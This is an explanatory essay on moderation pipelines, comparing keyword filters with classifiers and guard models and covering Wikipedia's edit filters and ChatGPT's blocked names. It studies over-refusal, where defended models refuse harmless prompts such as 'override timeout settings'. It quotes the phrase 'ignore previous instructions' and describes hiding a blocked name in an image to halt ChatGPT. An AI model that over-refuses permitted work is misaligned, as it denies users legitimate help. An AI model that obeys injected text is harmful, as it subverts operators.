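Escalation now blocks 495 harmless messages instead of 10. Neither layer's false positive rate has changed, so an operator who tested each layer separately would not notice the difference. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives a similar example with two models that have error rates of 10% and 5%. Both models err on the same 0.5% of texts if their errors are independent, and on up to 5% if they are not.

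Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for two layers. They use it for attacks that get past both, but it also works for harmless messages that both flag. If the layers flag shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of harmless messages, the share that both flag is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes. It is zero if the mistakes are independent. In the table it is about 0.16, which sounds weak but makes the number of wrongful blocks 50 times as high.

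*Agentic Security* (2026) warns that two stages built from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs, even with different prompts. A word list and a guard model have much less in common, but their mistakes may still be correlated. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that people who recommend stacking safeguards usually assume the layers fail independently because they look different, without measuring whether they do. Testing layers one at a time can also mislead in other ways. From separate measurements of seven safeguards, the two researchers would have expected the full stack to refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%.

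### Cohen's kappa

Researchers often measure how far two systems agree with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of texts on which the two systems agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged texts at its usual rate but independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

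In the table, the rule and the classifier agree on 99% of messages. By chance they would both flag 0.001% and both clear 98.901%, so they would agree on 98.902%. Kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.98902)/(1 − 0.98902), or about 0.09, which is close to zero even though the classifier repeats half of the rule's mistakes. If it repeated all 990 mistakes, kappa would still be only 0.18, because the classifier flags ten times as many harmless messages as the rule.

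A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that a classifier will correct a filter's mistakes. If the texts include real violations, kappa can be high even when the classifier would correct those mistakes, because two good systems will agree about the violations.

### An audit of four filters and three guard models

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four filters for training data with three guard models, using sentences from 102,727 English documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two of the filters were word lists: the mostly sexual blocklist used on C4, and HateBase's list of slurs. The other two were classifiers, HateBERT and one from the Dolma training collection. The guard models were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, an academic model.

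The blocklist's agreement with the guards, measured by kappa, was 0.249 for Llama Guard, 0.498 for MD-Judge and 0.504 for Qwen3Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guard. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with each other at 0.604, but Llama Guard agreed with MD-Judge at only 0.340 and with Qwen3Guard at 0.301. All three guards are supposed to take context into account, yet MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each agreed more with the blocklist, which ignores context, than with Llama Guard.

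This is a reason to suspect that the filter and the classifier make the same mistakes, but these kappas don't measure shared mistakes. A web crawl contains a lot of pornography, which is full of listed words and which a guard model should flag, so the two can agree when both are right. Measuring shared mistakes would require calculating agreement on sentences that people had labelled harmless.

The researchers also compared how often each system flagged sentences mentioning transgender and cisgender people:

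| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| HateBase | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The blocklist flagged transgender mentions 1.6 times as often as cisgender ones, and the same ratio for the guards ranged from 1.5 to 1.8. On this evidence, adding a guard after the blocklist would not narrow the gap.

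#### How far the flag rates can be trusted

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only on the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, and this selection can create a gap between the groups by itself. Suppose the blocklist flags 100 in every 10,000 mentions of each group, and the other filters flag another 100 mentions of the first group but only 25 of the second. Among flagged sentences, the blocklist's rate is then 100 in 200 (50%) for the first group and 100 in 125 (80%) for the second, although it flags mentions of both groups equally often. A guard that tends to agree with the blocklist would show a similar gap.

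The true gap may still be large, but we can't tell its size from the table. The evidence is better for women, whom the audit's guards and blocklist also flagged more often than men. Stranisci and Hardmeier's earlier comparison, which did not start from flagged text, found that C4's blocklist removed mentions of women nearly twice as often as mentions of men.

The audit's highest flag rates are for mentions of Central America. The blocklist flagged 99.3% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%. The paper doesn't give the size of this group, but HateBase flagged 0.2% of it, which requires at least 400 sentences. The high rates are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but repetition could plausibly explain them. If a few pornographic sites supplied most of the sentences, the rates would reflect the content of those sites more than how the filters treat Central Americans. The researchers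 accounted for sentences coming from the same document when they calculated the uncertainty in kappa, but not in the flag rates.

Llama Guard flagged 1.8% of mentions of people whose gender is fluid or nonconforming, the lowest rate of any guard for any group. All seven systems' percentages for this group are consistent with a sample of 55 sentences, so 1.8% would be one sentence.

#### What the annotators would have kept

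Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one from training data. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guards flagged. If their judgments are taken at face value, about nine in ten flags were mistakes, and the guards were no better than the filters.

The test's design made both the filters and the guards look worse. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the two disagreed. Text that both flag is more likely to be a violation than text that only one flags, so the extra disagreements understate the precision of each. The students also saw each sentence without the page around it.

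They also applied a different standard from the guards, weighing the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it. They would have kept an advertisement for call girls because removing it would make sex workers less visible. A guard whose policy covers sexual content is not necessarily wrong to flag that advertisement.

The students agreed on 85% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. If they were about equally strict, each would have removed roughly 17% of the sentences, both would have removed 9%, and at least one would have removed 24%. In the headline figures, only 9–12% of sentences are left to remove, so these are probably the sentences that both students wanted to remove. A service that removed every sentence either student objected to would have kept noticeably less.

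The classifiers often disagreed with the filters. Llama Guard cleared 78.5% of the flagged cisgender mentions, and the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* cleared nearly half of the documents that the paper's word list had escalated. But a classifier can clear a text wrongly, so neither figure shows how many of the filter's mistakes the classifier corrected.

### How a classifier learns trigger words

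A classifier can learn to behave like a keyword filter because of its training data. Suppose that 1,000 training texts contain the word "ignore" and 980 of them are attacks, such as "ignore previous instructions". A classifier that treats the word as proof of an attack labels 98% of those texts correctly, so training does little to teach it how the other 20 differ. "Ignore" becomes a trigger word, which pushes the classifier towards "harmful" whatever the context.

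If an operator trains a classifier on a keyword filter's past removals, every wrongful removal enters the training data labeled "violation", and the classifier learns the mistakes it was supposed to correct.

Decisions by human moderators can have a similar effect. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) trained a separate classifier for each of 60 Reddit communities on comments from 2016 and 2017. They had language models write 50 comments that contained the word "mod", short for moderator, but didn't criticise anyone. Sixteen of the 60 classifiers flagged all 50.

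In 16% of the communities studied, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that contained "mod". The researchers had balanced the data so that half the comments were removed ones, whereas Reddit's moderators typically remove about 5%. If the 90% comes from the balanced data, as it appears to, the balancing inflated it, and the equivalent in ordinary traffic is only about 32%. Some of these communities may also tolerate no discussion of their moderators, in which case the classifiers had learned the local practice correctly.

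#### "Ignore" and "override"

The best-known trigger words come from defences against prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions into a text to make a language model disregard the application's own. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, looked for words that were much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts. A language model and three human reviewers narrowed the list, which Li and Liu then used to produce 339 harmless prompts with one to three trigger words each. Each of the four open guard models they tested wrongly flagged more than 40% of these prompts. One model flagged a question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code.

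Li and Liu then trained their own guard and gave it every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word it flagged was a trigger word. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing those words, added them to the training data and retrained the guard. Its accuracy, averaged over attacks, ordinary prompts and the 339 test prompts, was above 83%. GPT-4o-mini had also written the test prompts, so the method might help less with sentences that people write.

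*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of five guards on the 113 prompts with three trigger words, first with those words and then without them. The table shows how much harmless text each guard flagged.

| Guard | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts without them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
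| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last column is the more useful comparison, because the ordinary prompts also differed in subject and style. The trigger words account for 30 percentage points of ProtectAI's false positive rate but only 11 of Lakera Guard's, so something else about the prompts must have caused Lakera Guard's other false positives. FMOPS and Deepset flagged most harmless text with or without the words, so they would be useless for correcting a keyword filter. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 did much better than the others.

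Training a language model to refuse attacks by itself can also make it react to trigger words. Li and Zhao's *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested several such models on 61 harmless technical texts containing phrases like "override timeout settings". The original Llama 3 refused none of them. It refused 70.5% after training with one defence, StruQ, and 24.6% after training with another, SecAlign. With so few texts, the margin of error on the SecAlign figure is about 11 points either way. The paper also reports 0.2% for Meta's version of SecAlign, but that figure must come from a larger set, since one refusal in 61 would be 1.6%.

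### Guard models that clear alarming but harmless text

Other guards handle these texts well. XSTest is a set of prompts for measuring over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Its harmless prompts contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports that its guard, ARBITER, flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 97% of the harmful ones. A keyword rule would match many of the harmless prompts, and a guard with these error rates could correct most of those mistakes.

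Before giving a verdict, ARBITER writes the strongest case that the prompt is harmless, then the strongest case that it is harmful, and compares the two. This makes it about ten times slower than a guard that answers directly (0.66 seconds per prompt against 0.07). *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a variant that makes the comparison without writing it out. The variant had fewer false positives on XSTest.

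The two-sided reasoning may not account for all of the improvement. Islam and colleagues also changed the training so that mistakes in the final verdict counted more than mistakes in the long reasoning before it. Without that change, the two-sided guard had a lower F1 score in eight of nine comparisons with a guard that did no reasoning. None of those comparisons used XSTest, so it is unclear which change reduced the false positives there.

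Results for other guards vary. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected only 22 of 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, another test of over-refusal. *PGuard* (2026) reports that, on average across XSTest and OR-Bench, one version of its own guard wrongly flagged 6% of harmless prompts, other versions flagged 14–15%, and a competitor called SIREN flagged 22%. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guards and finds that the ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 wrongly flag safe text much more often than they miss unsafe text.

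Medical questions are another useful test, because they mention drugs, poisons and death for ordinary reasons. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, gave four guard models 1,000 harmless medical exam questions and 1,100 harmful queries. Three small open models wrongly blocked 3.8–7.4% of the exam questions and caught about 95–99% of the harmful queries. OpenAI's moderation model blocked 0.2% of the exam questions but caught only 46% of the harmful queries. As a second stage after a filter, OpenAI's model would correct nearly all of the filter's mistakes on such questions, but it would also release many of the violations the filter had found.

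The most direct remedy is to add harmless examples with alarming words to the training data, as Li and Liu did, but the mistakes can reappear elsewhere. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes small classifiers that read a language model's activations and were trained on alarming but harmless requests. With a threshold suited to such requests, one classifier flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the language model itself refused 4% of them.

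### Counting the wrongful hits that the classifier clears

A classifier with a low false positive rate on ordinary messages may still fail to correct a particular rule's mistakes. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming tasks but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points. A rule's false positives resemble XSTest prompts more than ordinary messages, because each contains a word that somebody considered alarming enough to list.

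The operator can test the classifier on those hits directly. The sample labelled in log-only mode contained 50 wrongful hits and 150 correct ones, so most of the work is already done:

1. **Set aside texts the classifier has seen.** Remove any hits that were in its training data, and count copies of the same message once.
2. **Run the classifier on the wrongful hits.** Use the threshold, policy and earlier messages that it would have in live use, and count how many hits it clears.
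3. **Run it on the correct hits too.** A classifier that cleared everything would get a perfect score in the previous step.
4. **Replace the matched word in each mistake that the classifier repeats.** If it flags "How do I kill a frozen process?" but clears "How do I stop a frozen process?", it is reacting to the word.
5. **Sort the repeated mistakes by cause.** A classifier may clear every question about Linux and still flag most messages from people reporting threats.

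Suppose the classifier clears 40 of the 50 wrongful hits and still flags 135 of the 150 correct ones. It has corrected 80% of the rule's mistakes, with a margin of error of about 11 points. It repeated the other ten mistakes, whereas a classifier that clears 99% of all harmless messages would repeat fewer than one on average if its errors were independent of the rule's.

It may still be good enough. In the million-message example, escalation would now block 2,700 violations and about 200 harmless messages, up from 10. Its precision would be 93%, compared with 75% for the rule alone.

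If the classifier cleared only 10 of the 50, escalation would block about 790 harmless messages and its precision would be 77%. Adding the second stage would raise precision by about two percentage points but lose 300 of the rule's 3,000 correct blocks. Narrowing the rule, or having a person review its matches, would probably help more.

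## Auditing, explaining and updating the rules

Before narrowing a rule, an operator needs to know what it has matched and why it exists. If a user complains that a question about killing a frozen Linux process never appeared, the operator can look up the hit and see that the word "kill" matched, which moderator added the rule, and when. The operator can't identify the cause as exactly from a classifier's log. But a rule's log only covers individual decisions, so the operator can't use it to tell whether the whole list is fair or complete.

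### What an operator can reconstruct

To explain an old hit, the operator needs the message, the characters that matched, the resulting action and the version of the rule in force at the time. If a moderator narrowed the rule on Tuesday, the current pattern may not match a message that the earlier version blocked on Monday. A filter that normalises text should also log the normalised copy. Otherwise the log might show that the rule for "kill" blocked "k1ll" without showing how the digit became a letter.

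Software can record who changed a rule and when, but a person has to write down why. The Consumer Action Taskforce's *Abuse filter management* (2025) compares two versions, six days apart, of a wiki rule that limits who can post links, to reduce spam from new users. It includes notes on the rule's purpose, but one sentence excludes user talk pages from the limit and the next names them as the place where it applies, so a reviewer would still have to read the rule itself.

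An operator can test a proposed rule's full effect on past traffic only if the service has kept the messages that the filter allowed. Blocked messages alone show what a narrower rule would have released, but not what else a broader rule would have blocked. Even a full archive can't show how people would have responded to the new rule, since some would have reworded their messages after a warning.

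Reading the list does not show which words are missing from it. Finding them takes a labelled sample of messages that no rule matched. Fairness is also hard to judge by reading the list. It might contain forty slurs against one group and five against another because the language has more slurs against the first, or because nobody from the second group helped write it. Even entries that look reasonable can affect groups very unevenly, as when C4's blocklist disproportionately removed pages in African American English.

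### Explanations from classifiers and guard models

A classifier's basic explanation is a score. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), a paper on detecting vandalism in the public database Wikidata, describes the score as often more useful than a yes-or-no verdict. Patrollers can check the edits with the highest scores first, and the site can automatically undo edits above a stricter threshold. But an editor can't tell from a score of 0.85 what to change.

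Removing one word at a time can show which word raised a classifier's score, but this can mislead when two words are each enough to raise it. In a message containing both "kill" and "murder", removing either one might leave the score unchanged, so neither would look important.

A guard model can name a category of harm and write a reason that refers to the context and the policy, which a matched word can't do. However, the reason is generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the verdict. An operator can test the reason by changing the detail it mentions. If the reason given is a threat against a person, replacing the person with a computer process should reverse the verdict. If it doesn't, the reason was wrong or incomplete.

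A match explains what triggered a rule, but it doesn't justify the rule. Telling a user that "kill" matched doesn't explain why the service bans a message about computers. A useful notice gives both the match and the policy behind the rule, and the service can write the policy explanation for each rule in advance.

Some record-keeping works equally well for rules and classifiers. An operator who keeps old versions of a classifier can reproduce its past decisions and run a new version over last month's messages to see which verdicts change. The remaining advantage of rules is that a person can trace a verdict to one line and edit only that line.

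### Wikipedia's "Shouting" filter

Wikipedia's volunteers write "edit filters", which check each edit before the site saves it. Vaseva and Müller-Birn studied the English Wikipedia's filters in *You Shall Not Publish* (2020), which grew out of Vaseva's longer 2019 thesis of the same title. The filters work alongside ClueBot NG, a bot that uses machine learning to find vandalism and undoes it within seconds of publication.

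Filter 50, "Shouting", is meant to catch new editors who type in capitals. It matches an edit that meets all of these conditions:

1. The editor's account is not yet "confirmed". Most accounts become confirmed automatically after four days and ten edits.
2. The page is an encyclopedia article, not a discussion page.
3. The added text has more than 12 characters, not counting spaces.
4. The added text consists only of capitals, digits, spaces and punctuation, and has at least five capitals in a row. The regex for the five capitals is `[A-Z]{5}`.
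5. The text that the edit removes doesn't fit the same description, so correcting a phrase already in capitals is allowed.
6. The added text isn't one of several kinds of wiki code that use capitals, such as a redirect to another page.

On 10 August 2020, the user GandalfGray added "57SJ7HJWYBJ3QAAGSXCQ" to the top of the article on sea otters. The string has 20 characters, including six capitals in a row. Wikipedia showed a warning that the edit was probably unconstructive. The warning included places to get help and a way to report a mistake.

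Anyone who reads the filter's conditions can predict some of its errors. A new editor who adds the line "UNITED NATIONS" would get the same warning, because it has 13 letters, but one who adds "This otter is STUPID" would not, because of the lower-case letters.

A confirmed editor could add either line without triggering the filter. About a fifth of the enabled filters applied only to unconfirmed editors, and Vaseva asks why established editors may shout or swear when newcomers may not. The unequal treatment is visible in the filter's first line, but finding it in a classifier that used account age would require a test. Whether it is fair depends partly on how often each group's edits in capitals are vandalism, which can't be determined from the filter's text.

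### From logging to disallowing

Anybody can propose a filter. One proposal, on Wikipedia (2025), was to log every edit that tries to use a template (a reusable block of wiki code) that doesn't exist, but to warn only some of the editors. Its writer thought that warning everyone would be "far too bitey". If one of the few people with permission to write filters takes up a proposal, the recommended procedure is as follows:

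1. Test the pattern with the site's debugging and batch-testing tools.
2. Turn on the filter in log-only mode until there are enough hits to judge whether the problem is frequent and serious enough.
3. Announce the filter on a public noticeboard, so that others who manage filters can comment.
4. Add an action, such as tagging the edit, warning the editor or disallowing the edit.

After a warning, the editor can revise the edit or publish it unchanged. Disallowing an edit prevents its publication, so the guidelines reserve this for edits that "substantially all good-faith editors would agree are undesirable" and for cases where the community has reached consensus. The software could also block users or remove their privileges, but Vaseva and Müller-Birn found no sign in the logs that the English Wikipedia had ever used those options.

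Filters can also move back down the scale. During a wave of vandalism, the people in charge may set one to warn or disallow, then remove the action when hits become rare. They can also skip the log-only stage in "urgent situations", which the guidelines don't define, but they then have to watch the log closely for mistakes.

A filter's warning can explain what to do instead. A newcomer who deletes everything on a page may be a vandal, or may be trying to move the article without knowing how. The warning for this case points to the procedures for redirecting and deleting pages, and to a practice area for test edits. Because the message is written in advance, it fits less well when the newcomer has made a mistake its writer didn't expect.

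Both warnings and refusals link to a page for reporting false positives. Volunteers check the reports, help editors who meant well and use confirmed mistakes to improve the filters. These reports can't provide an error rate, because some newcomers will give up without complaining and some vandals complain about correct decisions. Vaseva leaves open how many hits were false positives and whether false positives had led anyone to shut down a filter. Labelling a random sample of the log would answer the first question.

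The number of hits does not measure vandalism. In January 2016, the filters recorded 372,907 hits, of which about 71,900 were attempts to create accounts. Most of those attempts were recorded by one filter that in effect only logged accounts that matched its criteria. Monthly totals stayed higher after that peak than before it. Although the site had logged every hit, Vaseva and Müller-Birn could not find a conclusive explanation for this.

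### Permission to change filters

In May 2019, 154 people could change the English Wikipedia's filters, and all but 11 of them were also administrators. The site had 1,181 administrators in March 2019. Only four people had joined the group that could change filters since November 2016, and some members had notices on their pages that they were inactive.

Some editors wanted all administrators to have access so that more people could use the tool. Others thought even that group was too large, because a patient troll could become an administrator and misuse the filters. The German, Spanish and Russian Wikipedias did let every administrator change the filters.

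Letting only a few people edit the rules protects against careless or malicious changes, but it also means fewer people can repair a bad rule outside working hours. In 2017, the English Wikipedia partly separated reading from editing by creating "edit filter helpers", who can read hidden filters but not change them. There were 19 helpers by July 2019. A company could similarly let support staff and outside reviewers see the rules and their logs, while allowing only a few people to edit the rules.

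### Why filters survived better models

When Wikipedia introduced the filters in 2009, it already had bots that undid vandalism. Supporters argued that filters would stop obvious but tedious cases, such as moving many pages to nonsense titles, before anyone had to clean up. They also disliked relying on bots with private code and a single operator who might not answer in an emergency. By contrast, any filter manager can repair a filter, whoever wrote it.

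Vaseva accepts that machine learning generally has better precision and recall, and gives several likely reasons the filters remain. They work reasonably well, other tools depend on them, and learning to read a regex is easier than learning to build a classifier. A rule also needs no training data and can target one persistent vandal. Vaseva did not interview the people who manage the filters, so these reasons are informed guesses about their motives.

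Speed is less of an advantage for rules than it was, because ClueBot NG can undo an edit before more than a few people have seen it. The argument about training data is also weaker now that an operator can edit a guard model's written policy. But computing costs still matter to a site run by a non-profit foundation. Wikidata receives about ten edits a second, or 864,000 a day. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* describes a model meant to check all of them on ordinary processors, a requirement that ruled out most large language models.

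The filters and the bots also use one another's results. One filter tags edits that reverse ClueBot NG's corrections, and another bot reads the filter log and reports to administrators the users who trigger certain filters. A change to a filter can therefore affect tools its author never looked at, and the filter's records may not list those tools.

### Public lists and hidden lists

A vandal who reads Wikipedia's "Shouting" filter will see that adding a lower-case letter to the line avoids it. The developer of the edit filters planned to hide them all to prevent this kind of evasion. Many editors objected that secret rules went against Wikipedia's principles and that nobody outside a small group could check them for errors or abuse. The community settled on hiding filters only where necessary, mainly those aimed at persistent vandals who would study them.

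This is how many filters of each kind Vaseva and Müller-Birn counted in January 2019:

| Status | Public | Hidden | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Enabled | 110 | 91 | 201 |
| Disabled | 35 | 118 | 153 |
| Deleted | 216 | 384 | 600 |
| Total | 361 | 593 | 954 |

Hidden filters made up 62% of all filters ever written but only 45% of those in use, probably because many targeted a particular person and were no longer needed when that person stopped. On the German Wikipedia, 43 of 81 enabled filters (53%) were hidden.

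Filter managers don't always follow the guideline. They hid some filters for general vandalism, including one for vandalism in capitals, although they usually made these public eventually. In a discussion on Wikipedia's *Edit filter noticeboard/Archive 9* (2021), an editor complained that one filter was private while a nearly identical one for a different kind of page was public. The same editor pointed out that volunteers who check usernames had written instructions to monitor a private filter that most of them could not see.

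Hiding a filter also prevents outsiders from checking the reason for hiding it. Vaseva could see the hidden filters' names and actions but not their patterns, and so couldn't confirm that they targeted particular vandals. The copy of the database available to researchers also lacked the table of past changes, which ruled out a systematic study of how the filters had developed. An operator that needs to hide a pattern can still publish its purpose, action, number of hits and the share of complaints that reviewers upheld. Outsiders can then dispute the purpose or the error rate without learning how to avoid the rule.

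### The names that ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". People then tried other names. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reports that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, produced the same error. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists three more: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

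The pattern of failures suggested a filter outside the language model. The names caused errors in any context, but only in ChatGPT, not in OpenAI's programming interface or its testing site for developers. After OpenAI fixed the problem with Mayer's name, ChatGPT responded that it wasn't sure why it had been unable to write the name, according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name*.

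OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. The company would not discuss individual cases, but said ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. Ars Technica traced the filter to Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT generated a false statement that he had been in prison for bribery. Turley had also complained publicly about a false accusation from ChatGPT, though he told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him.

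Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* called this explanation speculation, and the Ars reporter, Benj Edwards, defended it in the comments. The history makes it plausible for Hood and Turley but doesn't establish why each of the other names was on the list. When someone tested the name of another man who had sued OpenAI for defamation, it wasn't blocked. Outsiders could find entries by trying names, but they couldn't obtain the full list or the reason for each entry.

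Keeping the list private didn't prevent misuse once people had found some of the names. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, put "David Mayer" in faint letters in an image of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the image. Ars Technica suggested that a website could include a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from processing its pages. The block also affected everybody who shared the name, so a teacher with a student called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

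A hidden filter on Wikipedia can still warn the editor and offer a place to report a mistake. ChatGPT's users got a generic error, which some could easily have taken for a technical fault. Telling them that a rule had stopped the answer, and giving them a way to dispute it, would have made Mayer's case easier to report without disclosing any other name.

### From the review queue to a better rule

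A mistake leads to a better rule only if the person who finds it can change the rule or tell someone who can. On Reddit, volunteer moderators write patterns for AutoModerator, a tool that removes matching posts or holds them for review. Its matches go into a moderation queue, along with users' reports and the results of Reddit's spam detection. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 moderators, who together moderated more than 400 communities, about how they use this queue.

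Some moderators treated the queue as a daily checklist to clear, while others looked for patterns across a community. Looking for patterns helps moderators maintain a word list. If a moderator approves ten harmless posts containing "kill", the rule will still catch the next one unless someone notices that the same word caught all ten and changes the rule. This would be easier to notice if the queue grouped posts by the rule that caught them instead of listing them in order of arrival.

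Most of the moderators regularly left the queue to read the surrounding conversation or check the user's history and earlier decisions. Some also reported trouble coordinating with other moderators. The survey didn't measure how often moderators edit their rules, but it suggests that the queue often lacks the context needed to judge whether a filter hit was correct. An operator who wants to use moderators' decisions as test data should record what the moderators looked at as well as whether they approved the post.

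### An owner, a reason, tests and an expiry date

Rules stay on a list unless somebody removes them. The British Geological Survey's *Abuse Filter management* lists filters on its wiki that are still enabled but that nobody has modified since July 2015, including one for spam containing the phrase "Good post/site, admin." A filter that old should be checked, though it may still be useful if spammers still use the phrase.

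An operator can attach a short record to each rule. For the chat service's keyword rule, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | A named moderator, with a deputy |
| Reason | Threats against members, with links to the reports that prompted the rule |
| Pattern and scope | Whole word "kill", in English-language public channels |
| Action | Escalate to the guard model |
| Should match | "I'll kill you if you come back here." |
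| Should not match | "That takes real skill." |
| Matches, but the guard should clear | "How do I kill a frozen process on Linux?" |
| Next review | Six months after the last one, or when the guard model changes |

The last of the three tests records a known mistake that the operator accepts because the guard should correct it. If a moderator later changes the action from "escalate" to "block", the test will fail, which shows the team that the rule isn't safe to use for blocking.

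The routine for maintaining the list could then be:

1. **Test every change.** Run the rule's own examples, the shared set of harmless messages and a timing test. A second person should approve the result.
2. **Give emergency rules a short life.** A regex for a new jailbreak can skip the log-only trial, but it should expire within a week or two unless its owner completes the normal tests.
3. **Read complaints and random hits together.** Complaints reveal mistakes that matter to users, and the random sample shows how common mistakes are.
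4. **Check what the rule adds.** Measure the rule's marginal contribution again each time the classifier or guard model changes.
5. **Move an expired rule to log-only mode.** The operator can then see whether it still matches violations before removing it. An important rule, such as one that masks card numbers, should stay active while its owner completes the review.
6. **Keep retired rules and their history.** Wikipedia marks filters as deleted but leaves them in the database, so people can examine or restore them later.

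Maintainers should review a rule that has stopped getting hits rather than delete it automatically. One Wikipedia bot reports enabled filters that have matched nothing for 30 days. The report is useful for rules against a current wave of spam, but a rule that detects leaked access keys may match only once a year on average. If the leaks occur at random, such a rule has a 92% chance of no hits in any 30-day period. Its owner can check that it still works by running it on an artificial key.

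The reviews take time, so the number of rules should depend partly on how many the team can maintain. An operator with 200 rules, about as many as the English Wikipedia had enabled in 2019, would need to review about four a week to cover them all in a year. Wikipedia also limits the computing time its filters use. In 2019, all the active filters together could evaluate at most 1,000 conditions per edit. The limit is crude because some conditions, such as comparing two numbers, take much less time than others, such as searching a database, but it gives filter managers a reason to remove an old filter before adding another.
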